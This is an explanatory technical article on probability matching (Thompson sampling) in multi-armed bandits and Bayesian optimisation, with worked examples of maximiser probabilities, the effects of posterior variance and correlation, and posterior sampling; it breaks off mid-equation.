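# Probability matching in bandits and Bayesian optimisation: choosing each point with the probability that it is the maximiser

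## The problem and the rule

Probability matching is a rule for choosing which of several options to try next when the best one is unknown. The experimenter chooses each option with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. If the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that drug A works better than drug B, the next patient receives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. William R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for allocating medical treatments. The rule is now usually called Thompson sampling, although strictly speaking that is the name of the usual procedure for carrying it out.

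Statisticians and computer scientists apply the rule to "bandit" problems, and engineers and machine-learning researchers use it in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best input to a process that is slow or expensive to run. The two fields use different terms for almost the same problem.

### Learning and earning

"One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) opens with a gambler at a machine that has several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at random from its own distribution, which the gambler cannot see and can learn about only by pulling that arm. In the simplest version, the Bernoulli bandit, arm k yields a success with a fixed but unknown probability θ_k and a failure otherwise, and the gambler wants as many successes as possible in T pulls. A clinical trial has the same structure, with treatments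 as arms and patients as pulls. Internet companies face the same problem every day when they choose which banner advertisement to show each visitor to a website.

In Bayesian optimisation, the options are the inputs to an unknown function f rather than a row of levers, and there may be infinitely many of them. Suppose a chemist wants the temperature and concentration that give the highest yield but can make only a few dozen runs. Each run at a setting x returns a noisy reading y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random error. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) formulates the aim as locating the global maximiser of f with as few readings as possible. The chemist will never test most settings and has to judge them from readings at nearby points. The gambler cares about the reward from every pull, whereas the chemist may care only about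 the final setting, although much of the theory of Bayesian optimisation also counts the reward along the way.

Trials are costly in both settings, and each one brings in a reward and information. Scott (2010), in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, calls the trade-off between the two "earn vs learn". An experimenter who only earns, by always playing the arm with the best estimate so far, can get stuck on a worse arm. Suppose three arms have true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, all estimates start at 0.5, and the worst arm happens to succeed on its first two pulls. Its estimate rises above 0.5, so the experimenter keeps pulling it. With more pulls its estimate approaches 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the experimenter never tries the other two arms and never learns that they are better.

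Adding random exploration to fix this wastes trials on arms that are almost certainly not the best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, arms 1 and 2 have each had a thousand trials, with 600 and 400 successes respectively, and arm 3 has had five trials, with two successes. Arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1, so the experimenter would learn nothing useful from another trial of it, while arm 3 could still be the best. An experimenter who explores by picking arms uniformly at random gives arm 2 as many exploratory trials as arm 3. A better rule would need some measure of how likely each arm is to be the best, which requires a probability model.

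### Beliefs, regret and scores

The prior is a probability distribution over the unknown rewards that represents the experimenter's beliefs before any trial. After seeing data, the experimenter uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to the posterior. Under this rule, the posterior probability of a candidate value is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if that value were true.

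For a success rate, the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α+β). Each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate is equally plausible. With this prior, arm 3's posterior after two successes and three failures is Beta(3, 4), which has mean 3/7, or about 0.43. The curve narrows as the counts grow, so the posterior for arm 1, Beta(601, 401), is a thin spike close to 0.6.

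For continuous rewards, such as a yield, the usual choice is a Gaussian. If the prior for an arm's mean reward has mean 0 and variance 1, a single reading of 2 with noise variance 1 gives a posterior with mean 1 and variance 1/2. The posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and the reading because the prior and the reading are equally precise.

A Gaussian process extends this from a single number to a function. *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025), a survey of the field, defines the process by a mean function m(x) and a covariance function k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. The values at any finite set of points are then jointly Gaussian. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and an exact measurement gives f = 1 at some point. At a neighbour whose covariance with that point is 0.9, the posterior mean becomes 0.9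 and the variance drops to 0.19. At a distant point with covariance 0, both stay the same. Because a measurement at one point can give information about others, it is possible to search a continuum with a few dozen measurements.

Regret measures how well an experimenter has done. In a single round, it is the mean reward of the best arm minus the mean reward of the arm played, and total regret is the sum over all rounds. If the best arm has a success rate of 0.9 and the experimenter plays an arm with rate 0.8 ten times and an arm with rate 0.7 five times, the regret is 10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Scott notes that when the rewards are successes and failures, the unit is the expected number of lost successes. Regret depends on mean rewards, not on the luck of individual pulls. The experimenter cannot compute it during the experiment without knowing the best arm, so it is used in theory and simulations.

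An acquisition function is a score that the experimenter computes from the posterior for every point. The standard loop of Bayesian optimisation is to fit the Gaussian process to the data, find the point with the highest score, take a reading there, add it to the data and repeat. One common score is the upper confidence bound (UCB), the posterior mean plus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. With a multiple of two, a point with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5 scores 2.0 and is chosen over a point with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.1, which scores 1.7. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial for scientists, traces both UCB and Thompson sampling back to bandit problems. Thompson sampling fits the loop a little less neatly because its score is random, so two experimenters with the same data may try different points.

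### The maximiser probability

Write θ for everything unknown about the rewards, and μ_a(θ) for the expected reward of arm a if θ is the truth. Scott's definition uses an indicator, a quantity that can only be 0 or 1. Let I_a(θ) = 1 if μ_a(θ) is the largest of all the expected rewards under θ, and 0 otherwise. The maximiser probability of arm a is the posterior expectation of that indicator:

w_a = E[ I_a(θ) | data ] = ∫ I_a(θ) p(θ | data) dθ

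The probability w_a is the total posterior weight of the possible states of the world in which arm a is the best arm. Probability matching is the rule of choosing arm a for the next trial with probability w_a.

In a case small enough to work by hand, two arms have flat priors on their success rates, and arm A has had one trial, a success. A's posterior is Beta(2, 1), with density 2x, and B's is still uniform, so the chance that B's rate lies below x is x. The probability that A is the maximiser is therefore the integral of 2x · x from 0 to 1, which is 2/3, and the rule chooses A for the next trial with that probability. If A is chosen and fails, its posterior becomes Beta(2, 2), and each arm has probability 1/2 of being the maximiser. If A is chosen and succeeds, its probability rises to 3/4.

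In the example with three arms, Russo and colleagues put the arms' probabilities of being the best at about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The last figure is the chance that a rate with the distribution Beta(3, 4) exceeds 0.6, which is almost certainly about the rate of arm 1. So arm 3 gets nearly a fifth of the next trials, and arm 2 gets practically none. The analyst doesn't have to set a tuning parameter for how much to explore, which Scott counts among the rule's main attractions. When the prior treats all arms alike, as it does if little is known about them, the rule starts by spreading trials evenly and moves away from an even spread only as fast as the evidence allows.

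On a continuous domain, any single point typically has probability zero of being the exact maximiser, so probability matching instead uses the posterior distribution of the maximiser's location. It draws the next point from that distribution, so the point falls in any given region with the probability that the region contains the maximiser.

The quantity w_a has no standard name. Scott calls it "optimality probability". In *LITE*, a paper on computing it quickly, Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) call it "probability of maximality", or PoM, meaning the chance that a given entry of a Gaussian vector is the largest. *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (2021) uses "allocation probability", which describes its use.

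That quantity is the chance that an arm has the highest *expected* reward, not the chance that it will produce the highest *outcome* on the next trial. Suppose an experimenter knows for certain that arm A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and arm B 50 per cent. The maximiser probabilities are then 1 for A and 0 for B, so B gets no more trials. But if both arms were pulled at once, B would succeed and A fail with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and they would tie half the time. Someone who matched the chance of the better outcome, settling ties with a coin, would therefore keep choosing B 45 per cent of the time, however much data came in. Russo and colleagues call the confusion between these two chances a common misconception and warn against it when discussing Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible success rate, not a plausible result. In Bayesian optimisation, likewise, the maximum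 in question is that of f, and measurement noise matters only because it slows learning about f.

### Thompson's proposal and its revival

In a 1933 paper in *Biometrika*, Thompson considered how to divide a stream of patients between two treatments. Let P be the probability, given the results so far, that the first treatment is better than the second. Thompson proposed giving the first treatment to a proportion f(P) of the coming patients, where f is an increasing function. The second treatment is better with probability 1−P, so it goes to a proportion f(1−P). The two proportions must add up to one, so f(1−P) = 1−f(P). Probability matching is the case f(P) = P.

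According to Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, the reason for dividing patients between treatments was that a good treatment may look inferior early on by chance. If doctors then dropped it, no later patient would benefit from it. By continuing to give it to a smaller share of patients, doctors can discover the error, although this means that a minority temporarily receive a treatment that is probably worse. In 1935 Thompson extended the scheme to more than two treatments.

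Thompson's wider family of functions is still in use. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) describes a popular version for trials in which the new treatment's share is

P^c / (P^c + (1−P)^c)

for a constant c that the designers choose. This satisfies Thompson's condition for every c. At c = 1 it is exact matching, and at c = 0 it is an even split whatever the data. In between it pulls the shares towards one half: with P = 0.9 and c = 1/2, the leading treatment gets 75 per cent of patients rather than 90. Trial designers like the damping because with exact matching the shares can swing widely on thin evidence, and when the treatments hardly differ, the swings may well favour the inferior one. With many arms the equivalent, which Scott mentions as an option, is to allocate trials in proportion to a power of w_a. A power below one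 gives more exploration and a power above one gives less. I-SPY2, a large breast cancer trial, belongs to the same family. As *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2025) explains, designers of such trials usually link a treatment's share to the probability that it has the best expected outcome through some increasing function, and a popular choice lies between that probability and an even split.

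Few people took up the idea for decades. When Herbert Robbins posed the bandit problem again in 1952, this time without a prior, he was apparently unaware of Thompson's papers. Several researchers later rediscovered the rule independently. The link to Thompson is clearer in medicine, where *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) traces the practice of shifting patients towards the better-performing arm back to the 1933 paper. The older name is also still used there. In *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) refer to "Thompson's (1933) probability-matching rule" and combine it with a calculation of when a trial should stop.

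In 2010 Scott, working at Google, revived the idea for online experiments under the name "randomized probability matching". A website owner testing several versions of a page would want to avoid sending too many visitors to the bad ones. Exactly optimal strategies existed for some bandit problems, but they were hard to compute, relied on artificial discounting of future rewards and did not carry over to realistic models in which arms share features such as a font or an image. Matching needed only a posterior that a computer could sample from, and by 2010 computers could do that for a very wide range of models. Scott acknowledged that the rule was "not known to optimize any specific utility function". The case for it was that it was simple, general and performed well in simulations. Interest then surged, and seven years later Russo and colleagues listed Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter,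 Netflix and Adobe among the companies that had used it.

### The habit that shares its name

Psychologists use "probability matching" for something else, which they generally regard as a mistake. In a typical experiment, a participant predicts over hundreds of trials whether a ball will appear on the left or the right of a screen. The side is chosen at random on each trial, independently and with fixed odds. If the ball appears on the left 60 per cent of the time, the best policy is to say "left" every time, which is right 60 per cent of the time. Many people instead say "left" on about 60 per cent of trials and "right" on about 40 per cent. They are then right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017) gives a matcher's probability of being right as p² + (1−p)²,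 where p is the frequency of the more common outcome. This is less than p by (1−p)(2p−1), which is positive whenever p is strictly between one half and one.

Researchers still dispute why people do this. One leading explanation is that they think the sequence has a pattern and try to work it out. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, found some support for this in comparable experiments on humans and Guinea baboons. With two options, the human adults matched or nearly matched. With three, where a pattern would be harder to find, they moved towards always choosing the best one. The baboons did so even with two. Feher da Silva and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults and estimated that most participants looked for patterns, but that this reduced their performance only a little, and less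 than needless exploration did.

Thompson's rule can be recommended for a clinical trial even though matching is an error in the laboratory, partly because the two match different probabilities. The laboratory participant matches the frequency of an *outcome*, while Thompson's experimenter matches the probability that an *option is the best*. If two arms succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time and the experimenter knows this, the maximiser probabilities are 1 and 0. The experimenter therefore plays the better arm every time, as the psychologists advise, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the odds are unknown, the maximiser probability of a uniquely best arm tends to 1 as evidence about the arms builds up. A participant who keeps matching outcome frequencies will be right only 52 per cent of the time, even after learning the odds perfectly.

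While it is uncertain which arm is best, an experimenter who matches sometimes plays an arm that looks worse. Whether this makes sense depends on the feedback. As Feher da Silva and colleagues point out, participants in the prediction task have no need to explore, because they see where the ball appeared whichever side they named and so learn how the other choice would have turned out. But a doctor who gives a patient drug A never finds out how that patient would have done on drug B, and can learn about B only by giving it.

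In the example with three arms, a trial of arm 3 gives up about 0.17 expected successes, the gap between 0.60 and 0.43. But there is an 18 per cent chance that arm 3 is the best, and if it is, its rate exceeds 0.60 by about 0.09 on average. Knowing arm 3's true rate would therefore add around 0.017 expected successes to each later trial. The knowledge is useless if no trials remain, but over a thousand trials it adds about 17 successes, enough to make up for many trials of arm 3.

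The psychologists' objection therefore still holds in some cases. On the last trial, there is no later choice to learn for, so the best choice is the arm with the highest posterior mean. Matching on that trial gives 0.57 expected successes, compared with 0.60 for arm 1. The arm with the highest posterior mean is also the best choice throughout an experiment in which the results of every arm are visible after each round. Thompson's rule does not adjust for either case, because the probability that an arm is the maximiser depends only on the posterior. With the same posterior, an experimenter who matches explores as much with one patient left as with ten thousand. Matching is also not the best possible policy even when there is plenty to learn. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that an exact solution exists for independent arms with a known prior and discounted rewards. This is the Gittins index,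 which gives each arm a score for its long-run value. They also acknowledge that most researchers have therefore treated Thompson's rule as a heuristic.

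## How the posterior mean, variance and correlation set the probability

When the posterior is Gaussian and there are only two points, an exact formula gives the probability that each one is the maximiser from their posterior means, standard deviations and correlation.

### The two-point formula

Let the unknown expected rewards be f1 and f2, with posterior means μ1 and μ2, standard deviations σ1 and σ2, and correlation ρ. Point 1 is the maximiser if the difference f1 − f2 is positive. The difference between two jointly Gaussian quantities is itself Gaussian. Here it has mean μ1 − μ2 and variance

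s² = σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2

Subtracting the mean and dividing by s turns the difference into a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The difference is positive when that variable exceeds −(μ1 − μ2)/s. By symmetry, this is as likely as the variable falling below (μ1 − μ2)/s, so

P(point 1 beats point 2) = Φ((μ1 − μ2)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The means and variances therefore matter only through one ratio, the gap between the means divided by s.

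*Random inequalities II* gives the formula for independent quantities, as a tool for Bayesian clinical trials, and warns that intuition about such comparisons is poor. If two independent Gaussians have means 4 and 3 and each has standard deviation 1, the first is larger with probability 0.76, though some people expect it to be certain. People can also underestimate the probability. With 17 successes in 30 patients on one treatment and 12 in 30 on another, the first treatment is better with probability just over 0.9, even though the two posterior curves overlap a good deal.

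In the following cases, point 1 has mean 1.0 and point 2 has mean 0.8, so point 2 is always behind by 0.2.

| σ1 | σ2 | ρ | s | Gap divided by s | Probability that point 2 is the maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 40% |

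An experimenter who always picks the point with the highest posterior mean would choose point 1 in all five cases, while one who matches probabilities would choose point 2 in 8 to 40 per cent of trials, depending on the case.

### The effect of variance

Let δ be the gap between the two posterior means, and s the standard deviation of the difference between the two values. The trailing point's probability of being the maximiser is then Φ(−δ/s). If s increases while δ stays the same, −δ/s moves towards zero, so this probability rises towards one half without reaching it, and the leader's probability falls by the same amount. For independent points, s² is the sum of the two variances, so more uncertainty about either point raises the trailing point's probability.

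This explains why the two trailing arms in the example from Russo and colleagues had maximiser probabilities of about 0 and 0.18 despite similar posterior means. The arm with a thousand trials is behind the leader by about nine times s, and the arm with five trials by only about s.

Scott illustrates the effect by changing only the leading arm's uncertainty. The trailing arm has 20 successes and 30 failures. When the leading arm has two successes and one failure, the trailing arm's probability of being the better one is about 18 per cent. When the leading arm has 20 successes and 10 failures, which is the same success rate over ten times as many trials, that probability drops to 0.8 per cent. It drops because the leading arm's success rate is much less likely to be due to luck over 30 trials than over three.

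Scott illustrates these figures with a thousand simulated draws. The first is approximate, and exact integration for the two Beta distributions he plots, Beta(20, 30) and Beta(2, 1), gives 16.5 per cent. The Gaussian formula, with the same means and variances, gives about 14 per cent in the first case and 0.7 per cent in the second. The formula is therefore a fair guide even for success rates, though it is less accurate when an arm has only a few trials.

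### Why exploration fades

In the first two rows of the table, point 2's standard deviation shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 and its probability falls from 31 to 8 per cent. That comparison keeps its posterior mean at 0.8, but real readings would also move the mean. Suppose the experimenter tests point 2 until its standard deviation is 0.1. Before the readings come in, the new mean has a Gaussian distribution centred on 0.8, with standard deviation √(0.4² − 0.1²), or about 0.39. Half the time the new mean will be below 0.8, and point 2's probability will be below 8 per cent. About 15 per cent of the time the mean will be above 1.2, and the probability will be above 92 per cent. In the remaining 35 per cent of cases the probability will be between 8 and 92 per cent.

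The average over all these outcomes is still 31 per cent, because if the experimenter expected the data to lower the probability, the current figure would already be too high. Data leave a trailing point's probability unchanged on average but push it towards 0 or 1, and in either case the experimenter has less reason to divide trials between the two points.

The formula also shows roughly how fast a worse arm's probability falls as readings accumulate. Suppose the experimenter knows the best arm's mean well and has taken n readings of another arm whose true mean is lower by Δ. If each reading has noise with standard deviation σ, the worse arm's posterior standard deviation is about σ/√n, and its probability of being the maximiser is roughly Φ(−Δ√n/σ). When Δ and σ are both 1, this probability is about 2.3 per cent after four readings, 0.13 per cent after nine and 0.003 per cent after sixteen.

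In an experiment of T rounds, an arm whose probability has fallen below about 1/T will rarely get another trial. For large z, Φ(−z) shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2). Setting that equal to 1/T, with z = Δ√n/σ, gives

n ≈ 2σ² log T / Δ²

This argument is heuristic, but Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves that for Gaussian Thompson sampling the ratio of the actual number of pulls to this expression tends to 1 as T grows. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, simulated two arms with means 1 and 0 and noise variance 1, in 10,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. The number of pulls of the worse arm clustered around 2 log T, which is about 18. Exploration never stops, because log T keeps growing, but it becomes very rare. In a million rounds, the same arm would get only about 28 pulls.

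### Exact ties

If two points have the same posterior mean, the formula gives each a probability of one half, whatever their variances. But two arms with the same *true* mean do not, in general, end up with half of the trials each.

The posterior means of two identical arms still differ by chance. As data accumulate, this difference and s shrink at about the same rate, and after one large batch of trials their ratio behaves like a standard normal variable. Applying Φ to the ratio gives the probability that the first arm is better, which is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) proves that this is the limit as the batch grows. However large the batch, the probability is as likely to come out near 5 per cent as near 50, which is one source of the swings that lead trial designers to damp Thompson's rule.

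When the experimenter updates after every trial, early luck also affects which arm gets the later trials. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, work out two extreme cases with flat priors. In one of them, both arms always succeed. After n1 pulls of arm 1 and n2 pulls of arm 2, the probability of choosing arm 1 is

(n1 + 1) / (n1 + n2 + 2)

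This formula gives the probabilities in the previous section's worked example, where an arm's probability rose to 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two. Each pull of an arm makes another pull of it more likely, so an early lead tends to last. After n rounds, the number of pulls of arm 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n.

If both arms always fail, the numerator is n2 + 1 instead, so the arm with fewer failures is more likely to be chosen and the split tends to half and half. For success rates in between, Kalvit and Zeevi ran 20,000 simulated experiments of 10,000 pulls each and found that the distribution of the split flattened quickly as the success rate rose from zero. By contrast, they prove that a standard upper confidence bound rule gives each of two arms with equal means half of the pulls in the limit. Han extends the result for Gaussian Thompson sampling to any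 number of tied best arms, showing that their shares of the pulls remain random in the limit, with a distribution that depends only on how many arms are tied.

A lopsided split doesn't reduce the reward, as Scott points out, because the arms are equally good. But it matters for later estimates of how good each arm is. Halder and colleagues found that ordinary confidence intervals computed from such data contain the true mean less often than they should. To correct this, they multiply the posterior variances by a slowly growing factor γ before choosing, which divides the ratio inside Φ in the two-point formula by √γ. For tied arms, the undivided ratio stays around 1 in size, so the probability approaches one half as γ grows. They prove that two tied best arms then get equal shares in the limit.

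The drawback of inflating the variances is that a worse arm gets about γ times as many pulls. In a simulation with 10,000 rounds, Halder and colleagues used a γ of just under 10, and the confidence intervals had close to the right coverage. The inflated variances overstate the uncertainty, so the experimenter no longer matches the true maximiser probabilities.

### The effect of correlation

In Bayesian optimisation, the values at neighbouring points usually have a strong positive correlation. A chemist may have little idea of the yield at 70 or 71 degrees and still be confident that the two yields are nearly the same. In the table, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the trailing point's probability of being the maximiser from 36 to 13 per cent, although the variance at each point is unchanged.

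This is because the two points share part of their uncertainty. When both have standard deviation σ and a positive correlation ρ, each value is the sum of its mean, a shared random part with variance ρσ² and a separate random part with variance (1−ρ)σ². The shared part raises or lowers both values together, so which is higher depends only on the means and the separate parts. *Structure, Not Belief* (Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala, 2026) shows that the choice probabilities are exactly those for independent points with every standard deviation multiplied by √(1−ρ). This holds for any number of points if they all have the same standard deviation and every pair has the same correlation. With ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation of 0.4 is effectively 0.13.

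Positive correlation therefore reduces exploration, and Kakaria and colleagues found that it does so even when it doesn't reflect any real similarity between arms. They simulated problems in which the experimenter plays three or five arms at once out of 25 or 50. They sorted the arms into groups and correlated the random draws in Thompson sampling, most strongly within each group, without changing any arm's mean or variance. Over 2,500 rounds, this cut regret by 13.9 per cent when the groups reflected the arms' true quality and by 13.8 per cent when the groups were random. Multiplying all the standard deviations by 0.6 instead cut it by 27 per cent. So the gain in these problems came from exploring less over a short horizon, and information about which arms were alike added almost nothing. By 25,000 rounds, the reduction in regret had shrunk to 3 per cent for the correlated draws and 1 per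 cent for the smaller standard deviations.

If the correlation is real, the reduction is justified, because the data constrain the difference between the points more tightly than they constrain either value. When the correlation is perfect and the standard deviations are equal, s is zero, and the point with the higher mean is certain to be better, even if its value is uncertain.

When two points are positively correlated, raising the trailing point's variance can instead lower its probability of being the maximiser. Suppose the leader has standard deviation 0.4, the trailing point has 0.1 and the correlation is 0.9. The trailing point's probability is 26 per cent. If its standard deviation rises to 0.3 and the correlation stays the same, its probability falls to 14 per cent, because the two values now vary by similar amounts and mostly together, so the difference between them varies less.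 In general, raising σ2 increases s only if σ2 is greater than ρσ1, which is always true when the correlation is zero or negative.

With more than two points, correlation keeps near-copies from being counted several times. Suppose three points have the same mean and variance. If they are independent, each has probability 1/3 of being the maximiser. If two are almost perfectly correlated and independent of the third, they are effectively a single point, so each has probability of about 1/4 and the third has about 1/2. Menet and colleagues prove this more generally: when two near-duplicates are among any number of otherwise identical, independent points, they split the probability that a single point would have. This matters when an experimenter replaces a continuous range with a grid. Listing temperatures every tenth of a degree instead of every degree adds many points, but because they are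 correlated, the extra points don't make the region look more promising than it is.

### Three points

With three or more points there is generally no formula this simple, but independence still makes the calculation manageable. Later sections use the following posterior as an example, in which the values at the three points are independent and Gaussian.

| Point | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Maximiser probability |
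|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.506 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.255 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.239 |

To find the probability for A, suppose that its true value is f. A is the maximiser if B and C are both below f. By independence, the chance of that is the product of two values of Φ. Averaging over the possible values of f gives

w_A = ∫ p_A(f) Φ((f − 0.8)/0.4) Φ((f − 0.5)/0.8) df

where p_A is the posterior density of A. Menet and colleagues use the same one-dimensional integral for any number of independent Gaussian points. A computer can evaluate it by quadrature, which means adding up the integrand at closely spaced values of f. A rough check is possible by hand, because A's value is almost certainly close to 1. At f = 1 the two factors are 0.691 and 0.734, and their product is 0.508, very near the exact answer of 0.506.

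C is almost as likely as B to be the maximiser, even though C's mean is much lower. B's value is higher than C's 63 per cent of the time, but the maximiser must also exceed A, whose value is close to 1. With a target that high, C's larger standard deviation makes up for most of the difference in means. If the experimenter tested C until its standard deviation was 0.1 and its mean stayed at 0.5, C's probability would fall to almost zero, and A and B would have about 69 and 31 per cent, as in the two-point case.

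Comparing those figures with the table shows that adding C lowers A's probability by 0.18 and B's by 0.06, which together make up C's share. B's probability falls less, even proportionally, because B can be the maximiser only when its value is unusually high, and C is then less likely to exceed it.

With more than two points, the rule for whether variance raises or lowers a point's probability also changes slightly. According to an approximate formula by Menet and colleagues, more variance raises the probability if it is below one half and lowers it if it is above. With two points, this is the same as whether the point has the lower or higher mean. With ten nearly equal points, even the one with the highest mean has a probability of only a little over 10 per cent, so more uncertainty about it would raise its probability. If an independent point's standard deviation grows without limit, its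 probability tends to one half, because its value is almost sure to be far above or far below all the others.

The probability that a point is the maximiser does not measure how much better that point might be. When they beat A, B does so by 0.27 on average and C by 0.49. Multiplying each margin by the chance of beating A gives an expected improvement of 0.08 for B and 0.13 for C. By this measure C is the better point to try, although B is slightly more likely to be the maximiser. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between Thompson sampling and ReMax, a rule that takes the size of the possible improvement into account. Probability matching gives B slightly more trials than C, and would do so even if C's rare successes were worth far more.

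## Following the rule without computing the probabilities

In the three-point example, finding that A should get 50.6 per cent of the trials required an integral. An experimenter can follow the rule without evaluating any integrals, by drawing one complete set of rewards at random from the posterior and trying the point that is best in that draw.

### Why one draw is enough

Write θ̃ for the posterior draw. The experimenter plays arm a when a has the largest expected reward under θ̃, which is to say when the indicator I_a(θ̃) equals 1. Since θ̃ has the density p(θ | data),

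P(play arm a | data) = P(I_a(θ̃) = 1 | data) = ∫ I_a(θ) p(θ | data) dθ = w_a

The last step follows from the definition of the maximiser probability. Given the data, the draw and the unknown truth have the same distribution, so the best arm in the draw has the same distribution as the truly best arm. With continuous posteriors for separate arms, exact ties have probability zero. The argument also holds on a continuous domain, where the draw's maximiser has the posterior distribution of the true maximiser.

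Scott calls this "implicit allocation". The explicit alternative is to take many draws, count how often each arm comes out best and pick an arm at random using those shares as probabilities. Even with 2,500 draws, the standard error of a share can be as large as one percentage point. A single draw takes much less computation and adds no error of this kind. The experimenter needs a fresh draw for every trial, because reusing an old one would mean playing the same arm again.

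The disadvantage is that the probabilities remain unknown. A single draw selects an arm, but the experimenter can't tell from it whether that arm had a 90 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of being the best. Anyone who wants to report these probabilities, or to stop the experiment when one is high enough, still has to compute them.

### Arms with success rates

For Bernoulli arms with independent Beta posteriors, Russo and colleagues write the whole procedure, Thompson sampling, in a few lines. In each round, the experimenter:

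1. draws a success rate for each arm k from its posterior, Beta(α_k, β_k);
2. plays the arm with the highest drawn rate;
3. adds one to that arm's α after a success, or to its β after a failure.

Replacing the draw in step 1 with the posterior mean would give the purely earning policy that can get stuck on a worse arm.

Suppose three arms start with flat priors. The table shows two rounds with one plausible set of draws. For comparison, it includes each arm's probability of being the maximiser, although the experimenter never computes these probabilities.

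| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior before round 1 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) |
| Maximiser probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Draw in round 1 | 0.42 | **0.77** | 0.15 |
| Posterior before round 2 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) |
| Maximiser probability | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Draw in round 2 | **0.81** | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Posterior after round 2 | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) |
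| Maximiser probability | 1/10 | 3/5 | 3/10 |

In round 1, arm 2 has the highest draw, so the experimenter plays it, and it succeeds. In round 2, arm 2 has the highest posterior mean, 2/3, but arm 1 has the highest draw, so the experimenter plays arm 1. With these posteriors, that happens a quarter of the time. Arm 1 fails, so its later draws will tend to be lower.

The procedure works for any model from which a computer can sample. The experimenter draws a value for every unknown quantity and takes the action that would be best if those values were true. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with a commuter who is learning which of 184,756 possible routes to work is fastest. Computing a maximiser probability for every route would be laborious. Instead, the commuter draws a travel time for each stretch of road and uses a standard algorithm to find the shortest path given those times. In their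 simulations, this commuter's regret per trip soon fell close to zero, whereas a commuter who always took the route with the best estimate did far worse.

### A Gaussian process

In Bayesian optimisation, the posterior draw is a whole function. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) gives the procedure in the same form. The experimenter computes the Gaussian process posterior from the data so far, draws a function g from it, measures f at the maximiser of g, and adds the measurement to the data.

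Drawing g and maximising it are both harder than the same steps with Beta arms. A function on a continuous domain has infinitely many values, so a computer cannot draw them one by one. Once it has some representation of g, it must search that representation for the highest point.

### Why the draw must be joint

The values at neighbouring points in a Gaussian process are correlated, so they have to be drawn together from their joint posterior. Drawing each value separately from its own posterior is much easier, and it is correct in the Beta example because the arms' posteriors are independent. In a Gaussian process, separate draws lose the correlation. For two points with a correlation of 0.9, this raised the chance of choosing the point with the lower posterior mean from 13 to 36 per cent.

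The error is worse with many points. Suppose the experimenter knows that f equals 2 at one point and has no data from a distant region, where the posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere. Suppose also that f is so smooth that its values across the region are almost identical. The region then contains the maximiser only if this common value exceeds 2, which has probability 2.3 per cent. If the experimenter covers the region with 10 grid points and draws each value independently, at least one draw exceeds 2 about 21 per cent of the time. With 100 grid points, this rises to 90 per cent. The finer grid adds no information about f, but it sends most of the trials to a region that is very unlikely to contain the maximiser.

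Separate draws therefore explore too much when correlations are positive, and too little when they are negative.

Correlation matters when updating the posterior as well as when drawing from it. In another version of the commuting problem, Russo and colleagues let random events such as the day's weather slow many roads at once. A commuter whose model included these shared delays did substantially better than one who updated the belief about each road as though its delays were independent of those on other roads.

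### Ways to draw a function

The most direct method is to replace the domain with a grid of M points and draw the M values jointly. Let μ be the vector of posterior means and Σ the posterior covariance matrix. A Cholesky factor of Σ is a lower triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ. If e is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, then

g = μ + Le

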